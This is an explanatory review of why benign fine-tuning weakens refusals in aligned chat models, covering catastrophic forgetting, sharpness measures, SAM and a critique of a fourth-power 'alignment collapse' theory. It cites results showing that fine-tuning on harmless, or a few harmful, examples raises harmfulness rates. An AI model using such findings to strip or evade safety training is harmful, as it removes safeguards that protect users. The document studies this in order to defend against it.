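# Flat minima, catastrophic forgetting and the durability of safety training under benign fine-tuning

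## What flat minima, forgetting and benign fine-tuning are

Companies that want a chatbot for a particular job often take a finished chat model and train it a little further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students, using only harmless examples of ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The new model tutors well, but it also answers some requests that the original model refused, such as requests for a phishing email or a piece of malware. The company didn't intend this and won't find out unless someone tests for it.

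Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, described a hypothetical tutor much like this one, then found the same kind of loss in real models. Older work on neural networks suggests one possible explanation. Networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and they seem to lose less when their earlier training ended in a "flat" place, where small changes to the network do little damage. If a chat model that stops refusing has lost an old skill in this sense, flatness might explain the loss and even predict which models will stop refusing.

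### Weights, loss and refusal

A language model is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights so as to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on some set of examples. In the fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues studied, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, uᵢ for a user's message, sᵢ for the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and aᵢ for the answer the trainer wants. The loss is low when the model gives the wanted answers a high probability. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The displacement is the vector from the weights before training to the weights after it. Full fine-tuning can change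 every weight, while LoRA, which uses less memory, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them.

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a very large amount of text, then train it to follow instructions and give the answers that human raters prefer. This later training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The model saved at the end is called the aligned checkpoint. In benign fine-tuning, someone with no harmful intent trains the aligned checkpoint further on data with no harmful content.

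### Catastrophic forgetting

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual account of why networks lose old skills. When a network learns task A and then task B, training on B changes the weights that mattered for A, because nothing in the loss for B penalizes changes to them. Performance on A then drops, often abruptly. The problem goes away if training interleaves data from both tasks. In replay, the practical version of this, the trainer keeps some examples of the earlier material and mixes them into later training.

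Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, put a number on the loss. Write L₁ for the loss on the first task, w₁ for the weights after learning it, and w₂ for the weights after learning the second task as well. Forgetting is then

F₁ = L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁)

This measures how much worse the network has become at the old task, but it doesn't identify the cause or measure what the network learned in exchange. A model whose weights barely change during fine-tuning will forget little, but it will also learn little. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tune each model under many settings and plot the learning–forgetting frontier, which is the least forgetting achievable at each level of success on the new task. Any claim that a method preserves refusals needs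 the same check, since a method can preserve them simply by preventing the model from learning.

### Counting lost refusals

The usual measure of lost refusals is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, though benign fine-tuning involves no attacker. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute ASR in the standard way, by giving the model a fixed set of requests and having a second language model judge whether each answer is safe.

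Qi and colleagues reported a stricter measure than the ASR. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Some researchers don't use a judge. In *Safety Offset Learning*, for example, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful when the answer contains no refusal phrase, so a rambling, useless answer would count as a success. These scoring rules can give different rates for the same model, so rates from different papers shouldn't be compared as though they were on the same scale.

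Results can vary even within one laboratory. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. A difference of a few points between two training methods, each run once, is therefore weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

### The 2023 observation

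Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, which are widely used public collections of instructions and answers. Each model went through the data once. For Llama-2, they used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. They kept the system prompt the same before and after fine-tuning so that the prompt could not explain any change in safety.

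| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave fully harmful answers to 53 of 330 requests, up from one. Training on openly harmful examples did more damage. When the same team used 100 of them instead, the rates reached 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2. After benign fine-tuning, requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more likely to get harmful answers than requests in other categories, in both models and with every benign dataset.

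The paper offered two possible causes without deciding between them. One was catastrophic forgetting of the safety training. The other was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that training hard on helpfulness makes a model less likely to refuse. Qi and colleagues also tried something close to replay, mixing 250 to 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca. This lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to roughly 20%, still far above the original 5.5%, which fits forgetting only loosely. They pointed out that the added examples were a weaker kind of safety training than the human-feedback training behind the original model, so the experiment can't determine whether forgetting was the cause.

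These models are old now, but work from 2026 still finds the effect in newer open ones. Guo and colleagues report it in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on school maths problems, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in models that take sound as input. The size of the effect varies a good deal, and Wang and colleagues saw only modest damage from ordinary benign data in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 models they tested.

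### Sharp and flat solutions

The loss of a network with a single weight can be plotted as a curve against that weight, and training ends at the bottom of a valley in the curve. In a simple example, the loss near the bottom is ½·a·w², where w is the distance from the lowest point and a is the curvature. Moving the weight by 0.1 from the bottom then raises the loss by 0.5 in a narrow valley with a = 100, but by only 0.005 in a wide valley with a = 1. The narrow valley is a sharp solution and the wide one is flat, even if the two bottoms are equally low.

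Real networks have many weights, and the loss can curve steeply in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and researchers usually summarize them with either the largest eigenvalue or the trace. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it is proportional to the average curvature.

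The largest eigenvalue and the trace can rank solutions differently by flatness. For example, in a network with 100 weights, solution A might have one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of zero, while solution B has 100 eigenvalues of 1. A is ten times sharper than B by largest eigenvalue (10 against 1), but B is ten times sharper by trace (100 against 10). Which measure matters depends on how later training moves the weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that if the displacement spreads evenly over all directions, the trace should track forgetting better than the largest eigenvalue does. But if later training moves the weights along A's one steep direction, A is more fragile. Watts and colleagues therefore also measure directional curvature, the curvature along one given direction. They use the direction in which fine-tuning actually moves the weights, which is known only after fine-tuning.

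Sharpness is defined relative to a particular loss. The same weights can be in a flat region of the loss on ordinary text and a sharp region of the loss on refusing harmful requests. Calling a model flat means little unless the paper specifies both the loss and the measure of sharpness.

Computing a full Hessian is infeasible for a large model, so many studies use the Fisher information matrix instead. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) explains that each diagonal entry measures how much a small change to one weight would change the network's output. The entry is the squared derivative of the log-probability of an output with respect to that weight, averaged over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this matrix because it matches the second derivatives of the loss near a minimum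 but requires only first derivatives to compute.

Many researchers use a shortcut, the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the dataset instead of outputs from the model's predictions. Guo and colleagues compute it with refusals as the labels and treat its largest eigenvalue as their measure of sharpness. The empirical Fisher is not interchangeable with the exact one as a measurement, because a model that fits its labels badly has large gradients, which can make its empirical Fisher large however flat the minimum is. Van de Ven compared versions of the matrix inside elastic weight consolidation, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method of penalising changes to weights with large Fisher values. On a sequence of small image-classification tasks, final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical one and 69.5% with no protection.

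### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a method, SAM for short, that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. They define sharpness as the largest rise in loss that any move of length ρ or less can cause, and SAM minimises the loss at that worst nearby point. Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

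1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights, using one batch of examples.
2. Step uphill along that gradient, by a distance of exactly ρ.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3.

The one-weight valley shows why this favours flatness. At a small distance w from the bottom, the ordinary gradient is a·w and the gradient after the uphill step is a·(w + ρ), so SAM pushes harder by a·ρ. With ρ = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues found to be a solid default, the extra push is 5 in the narrow valley and 0.05 in the wide one. As a result, the weight keeps overshooting the bottom of the narrow valley and can settle much more easily in the wide one.

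Each SAM step needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation, so Foret and colleagues gave their ordinary runs up to twice as many passes through the data. SAM found flatter solutions. In an image classifier, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. Foret and colleagues designed SAM to improve accuracy on unseen data, not to reduce forgetting. A variant called ASAM rescales the perturbation to the weights, which matters because, as Watts and colleagues note, sharpness can depend on how a network is parameterised.

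### From flatness to refusal

The idea under examination can be written as a short argument:

- Networks in flat solutions forget less when they learn something new.
- A chat model that stops refusing after benign fine-tuning has forgotten its safety training.
- So a flatter aligned checkpoint should keep more of its refusals.

The premise about flat solutions is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed for networks that learn one task after another. They relied on an approximation in which forgetting grows with the curvature of the loss and the squared distance the weights move. For the premise to apply to refusal, the loss on refusing harmful requests has to be flat in the directions that benign fine-tuning moves the weights. Changes in that loss also don't translate directly into changes in attack success rate (ASR). The loss can rise quite a bit without changing a single answer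 if the model was much more likely to refuse than comply, while a small rise can change many answers if refusal was only slightly more likely.

The premise about forgetting is true almost by definition if forgetting just means doing worse at something learned earlier. Many people also take the word to mean that training has erased what the model knew. Guo and colleagues doubt this, since a handful of safety examples brings the refusals back. Their doubt doesn't defeat the argument, because Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition doesn't require erasure. The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness is a bigger problem for the argument. If harmless examples teach a general habit of complying, fine-tuning will push the weights in the direction that undoes refusal, and a checkpoint that is flat on average gives little protection against that.

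The argument concerns one of two uses of SAM that often get confused, in which a developer flattens the checkpoint before releasing it. Watts and colleagues do this by applying SAM during pretraining, or in a short phase near its end, and then fine-tuning with a standard optimiser. However, they flatten the pretraining loss, and their models go through no safety training before the fine-tuning, so the result is not yet the flat aligned checkpoint that the argument requires.

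Whoever does the later fine-tuning can also use SAM. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2 models in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, and Guo and colleagues did it with ASAM on aligned ones. By then the original checkpoint and the curvature of its refusal loss are fixed, and SAM flattens the loss on the new data around the new solution. This may still reduce forgetting, for instance by changing where the weights end up or how far they move, but neither success nor failure would show whether flat checkpoints keep their refusals.

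The model's developer also decides whether to release a flatter checkpoint, while whoever controls the fine-tuning settings decides whether to use SAM. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes through the data. A customer in that position cannot choose SAM, but would automatically get any benefit from a flatter checkpoint.

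## The mathematical argument that flat solutions forget less

The claim that flat solutions forget less comes from a short derivation by Mirzadeh and colleagues. As before, forgetting is the rise in the first task's loss, L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁), and the displacement is Δ = w₂ − w₁.

1. Expand the old loss around the old solution. For a short displacement, L₁(w₂) ≈ L₁(w₁) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, where g is the gradient of the old loss at w₁ and H is its Hessian there.
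2. Drop the gradient term. If training on the first task ended at the bottom of a valley, the slope there is about zero, and forgetting is approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ.
3. Replace the Hessian with its largest eigenvalue, λmax. No direction curves more steeply than that, so ½ΔᵀHΔ is at most ½λmax‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the displacement.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the old loss has curvature 100 along one of them and 1 along the other. The formula then gives:

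| Sharp curvature | Direction of the move | Distance | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | along the sharp direction | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | along the flat direction | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 100 | at 45 degrees | 0.1 | about 0.25 |
| 50 | along the sharp direction | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 50 | along the sharp direction | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights can alone change the forgetting a hundredfold. Halving the curvature in the sharp direction halves the forgetting if the weights move the same distance, but forgetting grows with the square of that distance. If fine-tuning moves the weights twice as far in the flatter model, forgetting is 1.0, double that of the sharper model. An increase in distance of about 40% is enough to cancel the benefit of halving the curvature.

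Both approximations can fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the quadratic formula can be arbitrarily inaccurate for a long move, but defend it by citing evidence that the losses of very large networks are almost convex near their minima. Training also usually stops slightly short of the minimum, where the slope isn't zero. If it stops 0.01 short in the direction with curvature 100, the slope there is 1, and moving a further 0.1 uphill adds 0.1 to the forgetting, in addition to the 0.5 from curvature.

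A flatter minimum for the new task can also reduce forgetting, because the weights may travel less before training stops. Suppose fine-tuning stops once the new loss is within 0.005 of its minimum. The weights then stop 0.01 from the bottom of a valley with curvature 100, but 0.1 from the bottom of a valley with curvature 1. If the bottom is 0.3 from the old solution, the weights travel 0.29 in the narrow valley and only 0.2 in the wide one, which cuts the squared distance by more than half. This is one way SAM could reduce forgetting if the person fine-tuning the model uses it. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the effect disappears if training continues to the bottom, though they suspect that wide minima also tend to be closer to each other.

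### Which curvature counts

Watts and colleagues write the same formula as ½‖Δ‖²κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖² is the directional curvature along the displacement. It is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared displacement along its eigenvector. Replacing κ with the largest eigenvalue means assuming that the whole displacement lies along the direction of highest curvature. The trace divided by the number of parameters is the value of κ when the displacement is spread evenly over all the eigenvectors.

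With many weights, these assumptions lead to very different results. In the previous section's 100-weight example, solution A had one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of zero, and solution B had 100 eigenvalues of 1. For a move of length 0.1, the bound on forgetting based on the largest eigenvalue is 0.05 for A and 0.005 for B. If the move is in a random direction, the expected forgetting is 0.0005 for A and 0.005 for B.

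The bound can be extremely loose. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' small image classifiers, λmax was 2.19, the weights moved 73.1 and forgetting was 1.61, but the bound was about 5,850. It can also rank networks in the wrong order. One training setup had a bound of about 33,600 and forgetting of 4.77, while another had a bound of about 21,500 and forgetting of 12.45. The bound still correlated well with forgetting across their many training setups, but it can't reliably show which of two particular networks will forget more.

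The trace is a better guide when the new task is unrelated to the old one's sharp directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, proved a version of this for safety. If fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance in a random direction, the expected loss of safety is proportional to the trace of the Fisher information matrix divided by the number of weights. In a model with billions of weights and only a few sharp directions, this expected loss is close to zero. But benign fine-tuning does damage safety, so they conclude that its direction can't be random.

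So only the curvature along the actual displacement determines how much a network forgets, and a developer can't measure that in advance. Watts and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't know what tasks people will fine-tune the model on, and even with a known task couldn't predict the direction fine-tuning will take from the final checkpoint. Practical methods therefore lower curvature more generally. SAM is thought to reduce the trace when it uses one example at a time and the largest eigenvalue when it uses the whole dataset. A large learning rate η is thought to keep the largest eigenvalue near or below 2/η. Only experiments can show whether either method also lowers κ, and Watts and colleagues tested this in language models.

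### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian can change without any change in what a network does. In many networks, tripling the weights in one layer and dividing those in the next by three can change both measures while leaving every output the same.

Two sets of weights can give a network the same outputs but different curvature. For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by θ₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by θ₂. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the loss is ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (3, ⅓) give identical outputs for every input, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 for the first pair and about 9.1 for the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that in networks of this kind, for any minimum with a non-zero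 Hessian, another minimum gives the same outputs and has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can be made large at once.

They were writing about generalization (accuracy on unseen data), where the objection is severe because two networks with identical outputs are equally accurate. But forgetting also depends on where later training takes the weights, and rescaling changes the displacement as well as the Hessian. Moving θ₁ from 1 to 1.1 in the first network raises the loss by 0.005. The equivalent move in the second network takes θ₁ from 3 to 3.3. This is three times as far, but the curvature is one-ninth as large, so the loss rises by the same 0.005. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) makes this point for changes of coordinates in general. At a minimum, ΔᵀHΔ stays the same if one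 transforms the displacement along with the Hessian. The trace and eigenvalues change unless one also accounts for how the new coordinates change distances.

However, ordinary gradient descent doesn't make the equivalent move. Suppose the correct output in a new task is 2, and training takes one step with a learning rate of 0.01. The old loss rises by about 0.0002 from (1, 1) and by about 0.004 from (3, ⅓), roughly twenty times as much. The sharper network forgets more per step, but it also learns more per step, and in this simple case the two networks have forgotten equally once they have learned equally. This is another reason to compare models along the learning–forgetting frontier rather than after a fixed number of steps.

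Another reply is to adjust the measure of sharpness for the scale of the weights. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed adaptive sharpness, which is SAM's measure except that it divides the change in each weight by that weight's size before applying the length limit ρ. A weight of 3 can therefore move nine times as far as a weight of ⅓. This cancels the effect of the rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for small ρ, adaptive sharpness at a minimum depends on the largest eigenvalue of an adjusted Hessian, in which each entry is multiplied by the sizes of its two weights. In the example, that eigenvalue is 2 for both networks.

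*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) gives another such measure, which is unaffected by rescaling layers or neurons, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) gives one based on the Fisher information matrix. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this matrix is singular in networks with more weights than they need, so it isn't a valid measure of distance in those networks without some adjustment.

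Language models raise a further difficulty because the attention layers in transformers allow more than rescaling. One can multiply one set of attention weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in another set without affecting the output. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, note that adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for this. They suspect this is why Andriushchenko and colleagues found little correlation between adaptive sharpness and generalization in transformers. Their own measure, geodesic sharpness, correlated much more strongly with generalization.

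All of these measures were designed to predict generalization, and the best one for that may not be the best for predicting forgetting. A measure that gives equivalent networks the same score will miss any difference in how an ordinary optimiser moves their weights. Directional curvature along the actual displacement avoids this problem, because multiplying it by half the squared distance gives the predicted rise in loss. The objection matters most when ranking separately trained models by their largest eigenvalue or trace, because part of the gap between two such models may come only from the scale of their weights.

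### What must hold for refusals

Nothing in the derivation depends on what the old task is. L₁ can be the loss on refusing harmful requests, w₁ the aligned checkpoint and Δ the displacement from benign fine-tuning. A flatter checkpoint should then keep more of its refusals, provided that:

- The refusal loss itself is flatter, in the direction that benign fine-tuning moves the weights.
- The weights don't travel further. If the flatter checkpoint needs a higher learning rate or more steps to learn the new task, the extra distance can cancel the gain.
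- The move is short enough for the quadratic formula to hold. A loss can be flat near the checkpoint and rise steeply further out.
- The gradient of the refusal loss is close to zero at the aligned checkpoint.
- A small rise in the refusal loss means a small change in how often the model refuses.

Springer and colleagues get a zero gradient by assuming that the aligned model already gives every answer exactly the probability its developer intended. They call this assumption idealised and say their main results also hold under weaker conditions.

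For chat models, the gradient of the refusal loss may not be zero at the end of training. At the minimum of a loss that combines helpfulness and refusal, the two gradients have to cancel out, but neither has to be zero. If they aren't zero, fine-tuning on helpful examples alone starts to move the weights in a direction that raises the refusal loss. If the slope in that direction is 1, a move of 0.1 raises the refusal loss by 0.1, while a curvature of 1 adds only 0.005. This would be a mathematical form of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023.

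A loss can have low curvature and still have a gradient. Applying SAM to the refusal loss itself might remove that gradient, because Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that, away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness at a small radius mostly measures the gradient's size. Applying SAM to the pretraining loss wouldn't necessarily remove the gradient of the refusal loss.

The link between loss and refusals is also weak because a refusal can depend on a single token, the word or part of a word that a language model writes at each step. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that those tokens therefore largely determine whether the rest of the answer is safe.

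Suppose a model always picks its most likely first token. For some harmful request, it gives a probability of 51% to a token that begins a refusal and 49% to "Sure". If fine-tuning swaps these probabilities, the loss on the refusal token rises by only 0.04, from 0.67 to 0.71, but the model now complies. If another model's probability for the refusal token falls from 99% to 60%, its loss rises by 0.50, but it still refuses.

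The change is less abrupt if the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. The chance of starting with a refusal then falls by 2 percentage points in the first model and 39 in the second. Either way, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how close each test request was to the tipping point, which the curvature of the average refusal loss doesn't measure. So two checkpoints with equally flat refusal losses could have very different ASRs after the same fine-tuning.

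### A bound on the loss of safety

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the safety gap that requires neither a zero gradient nor a quadratic loss. The bound applies when an aligned model is fine-tuned on a new task but its weights stay within a distance ε of where they started. The safety gap is the fine-tuned model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any model could achieve on that data.

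The bound rests on one assumption, called local Lipschitz continuity. Within the distance ε, the safety loss changes by at most Lₛ times the distance moved. Lₛ therefore measures how sensitive safety is to changes in the weights around the aligned model. The result is

safety gap after fine-tuning ≤ safety gap before + Lₛ·ε

This bound follows almost immediately from the assumption and is useful mainly because it makes the trade-off explicit. It also includes the earlier bound as a special case: if the aligned model is at the bottom of a quadratic valley, the smallest possible Lₛ is ½λmaxε, and the safety gap can grow by at most ½λmaxε². If the model starts on a slope, Lₛ is larger and the bound still holds. Both bounds cover the worst direction in which the weights could move, and benign fine-tuning may move them in a very different one.

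For the new task, Chen and colleagues assume that the task loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L_f. They conclude that fine-tuning lowers this loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L_f), where g is its gradient at the aligned model. Their proof uses a gradient step of length ‖g‖/L_f, so the guarantee holds only if ε is at least that large, a condition the theorem omits. With a smaller ε, the guaranteed improvement is smaller.

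Tightly limiting how far the weights can move protects safety but also restricts learning. A lower Lₛ lets the weights move further under the same safety guarantee, which is a theoretical reason to prefer a flatter aligned checkpoint. But the guarantee is only an upper limit on the damage. A checkpoint with a high Lₛ might lose very little safety in practice, so the theorem doesn't determine which of two checkpoints will keep more refusals.

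To test the effect of distance, Chen and colleagues treated Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, as the safety data and trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on it. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets with LoRA, adding a penalty for moving away from the earlier weights. A stronger penalty led to a smaller rise in the Orca loss, but the model learned less of the new task. The experiments don't test whether a flatter aligned model refuses more reliably after fine-tuning, because they didn't compare starting checkpoints with different values of Lₛ, and a loss on general instructions doesn't measure refusal.

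## A theory of how harmless training comes to change safety-critical weights

The quadratic formula uses the change in a model's weights to predict how much safety the model loses, but it doesn't explain why training on harmless data would move the weights in a damaging direction. In February 2026, Springer and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the curvature of the new task's loss. They define the loss of safety as the drop in the average log-probability that a model gives to the answers its developer intended.

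Their starting point is that a move in a random direction would hardly affect safety. If the move has length η and the model has n weights, the expected loss of safety is

η² · Tr(F) / 2n

where F is the Fisher information matrix for the safety behaviour and Tr(F) is its trace. Suppose a model has 3 billion weights, 100 sensitive directions with a curvature of 1,000 each, and no curvature anywhere else. A random move of length 0.1 costs about 0.0000002 on average, while a move of the same length along one sensitive direction costs 5.

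The simplest explanation for the damage benign fine-tuning does in practice is that the new task's gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues accept that this can happen, but their theory addresses a less obvious case, in which the first gradient does not point into those directions but the weights later move along them anyway.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

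Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned checkpoint and Q for the Hessian of that loss. P is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a small number of directions hold almost all the curvature of the safety loss, and the curvature in each is at least λ.
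- Initial orthogonality: almost none of the first gradient lies in those directions, so Pg is close to zero.
- Curvature coupling: the vector Qg does have a substantial part in those directions. Formally, the length of F^½PQg is at least some positive number γ.

The vector Qg describes how the gradient g changes as the weights move along g. The square root of the Fisher matrix, F^½, stretches each sensitive direction by the square root of its curvature. Coupling is therefore large when training soon turns towards directions in which safety is fragile.

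### The fourth-power law

The derivation treats training as a continuous process in which the weights always move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For plain gradient descent, time t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

1. At the start the weights move with velocity −g.
2. As they move, the gradient changes at a rate of −Qg. The velocity is minus the gradient, so the weights accelerate by Qg.
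3. The displacement after a short time is therefore Δ ≈ −tg + ½t²Qg, as for any object with a starting velocity and an acceleration.
4. Pg is about zero, so the part of the displacement in the sensitive directions is about ½t²PQg.
5. Putting this into the quadratic formula gives a loss of safety of at least about ½(½γt²)², or γ²t⁴/8.

For example, a model might have two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. The safety loss is 50y², so it has a curvature of 100 along y and none along x. The fine-tuning loss near the checkpoint is x + xy. At the start, its slope is 1 along x and zero along y, so the first small step changes only x. But the slope along y equals x, so once training has lowered x to −0.1, the next step also raises y.

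| Time | x | y | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

These are the leading terms. Each doubling of the time multiplies the loss of safety by sixteen.

Springer and colleagues think this fourth-power law explains why safety seems to collapse suddenly, since a run that follows it does only a sixteenth of its damage in its first half. But even a steadily rising loss can produce a sudden jump in harmful answers, because a small change in the probability of one token can turn a refusal into compliance.

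### Checking the algebra

In the corollary that states the law, the loss of safety is at least of order λγ²t⁴. Including λ counts the curvature twice, because γ already includes the Fisher matrix. In the two-weight example, PQg has length 1 and the curvature is 100, so γ is 10. At time 0.2, γ²t⁴/8 is 0.02, which matches the table, while multiplying by λ would give 2. The proof in the paper's appendix also ends with γ²t⁴, without λ.

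The extra factor would be correct if γ measured only the length of PQg, as in the informal version of the theorem. The error doesn't change the fourth-power dependence on time, but it overstates the effect of flatness. Halving the safety curvature in every sensitive direction halves the damage, whereas the corollary as stated would cut its bound to a quarter.

A more serious gap is that the published proof doesn't establish the corollary's claim that the law holds for all sufficiently short times. The safety loss of a real network isn't exactly quadratic, so the proof subtracts an error that can grow as t³. At very early times t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can exceed the damage the proof is supposed to guarantee. If the error were exactly t³ and γ were 10, the guarantee would be 12.5t⁴ − t³, which is positive only after time 0.08. By then the approximation to the path of the weights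 might no longer be accurate.

Springer and colleagues also emphasise that the sensitive directions rotate during training. Their main derivation keeps these directions fixed, so it doesn't depend on the rotation. In the appendix, they let the directions rotate at a rate measured by ρ, which reduces the guaranteed drift of ½γt² by up to ρt². Drift is then guaranteed only if γ is more than 2ρ, although the paper states the weaker condition that γ be more than ρ.

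It is unclear how much fine-tuning changes the geometry of the safety loss. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models preserve the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, but Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning concentrates the sharpness of the safety loss in late layers. The drift could occur either way, because it comes from the curvature of the new task's loss.

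### Whether real fine-tuning meets the condition

The theory implies a loss of safety only for a checkpoint and a task that together satisfy the condition, although Springer and colleagues call the loss "structurally inevitable". In a later abstract, listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, four of the same researchers more carefully describe the condition as sufficient for degradation and write that static protection "can fail" (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026).

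Low-rank sensitivity has the best support. Springer and colleagues cite a pruning experiment in which removing the 3% of weights most important to safety destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had negligible effect. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradients from safety examples lie in a low-rank subspace in several models, and that a single refusal example pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as a whole batch.

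Springer and colleagues' own measurement is weaker evidence. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of answers labelled safe or unsafe, and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. A Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of the low rank they observed comes from the small sample.

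Initial orthogonality is more doubtful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models for directions that matter only for safety. They extracted the main directions of the weight change that alignment had produced. Training on maths and training on harmful answers each put about the same share of their movement into these directions as into random ones. But the movement in these directions had more effect. Keeping only that part of the maths update preserved more of the maths gain than keeping an equally large random part, and keeping only that part of the harmful update made the model more harmful.

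Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole weight updates and found that the main directions of maths training overlapped with those of safety training by more than chance. In models they had tuned specifically for safety, this overlap was larger than the overlap between harmful training and safety training. The directions that matter for safety may be the ones that matter for learning in general, in which case there is no particular reason to expect a maths gradient to avoid them. This evidence is indirect, because the study derived its directions from finished weight changes, while the theory is about Fisher eigenvectors and the first gradient.

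The theory also assumes that the safety loss has no slope at the aligned checkpoint. The appendix offers a weaker assumption, that a small move can improve safety by at most an amount proportional to the cube of its length. This also rules out a slope, because on a slope a small move in the right direction would improve safety in proportion to its length. So the theory leaves out the possible tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

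The alternatives predict different rates of damage early in training:

| Situation at the aligned checkpoint | Loss of safety grows with | Effect of doubling the time |
|---|---|---|
| The safety loss slopes upwards in the direction of training | t | 2 times |
| No slope, but the first gradient enters sensitive directions | t² | 4 times |
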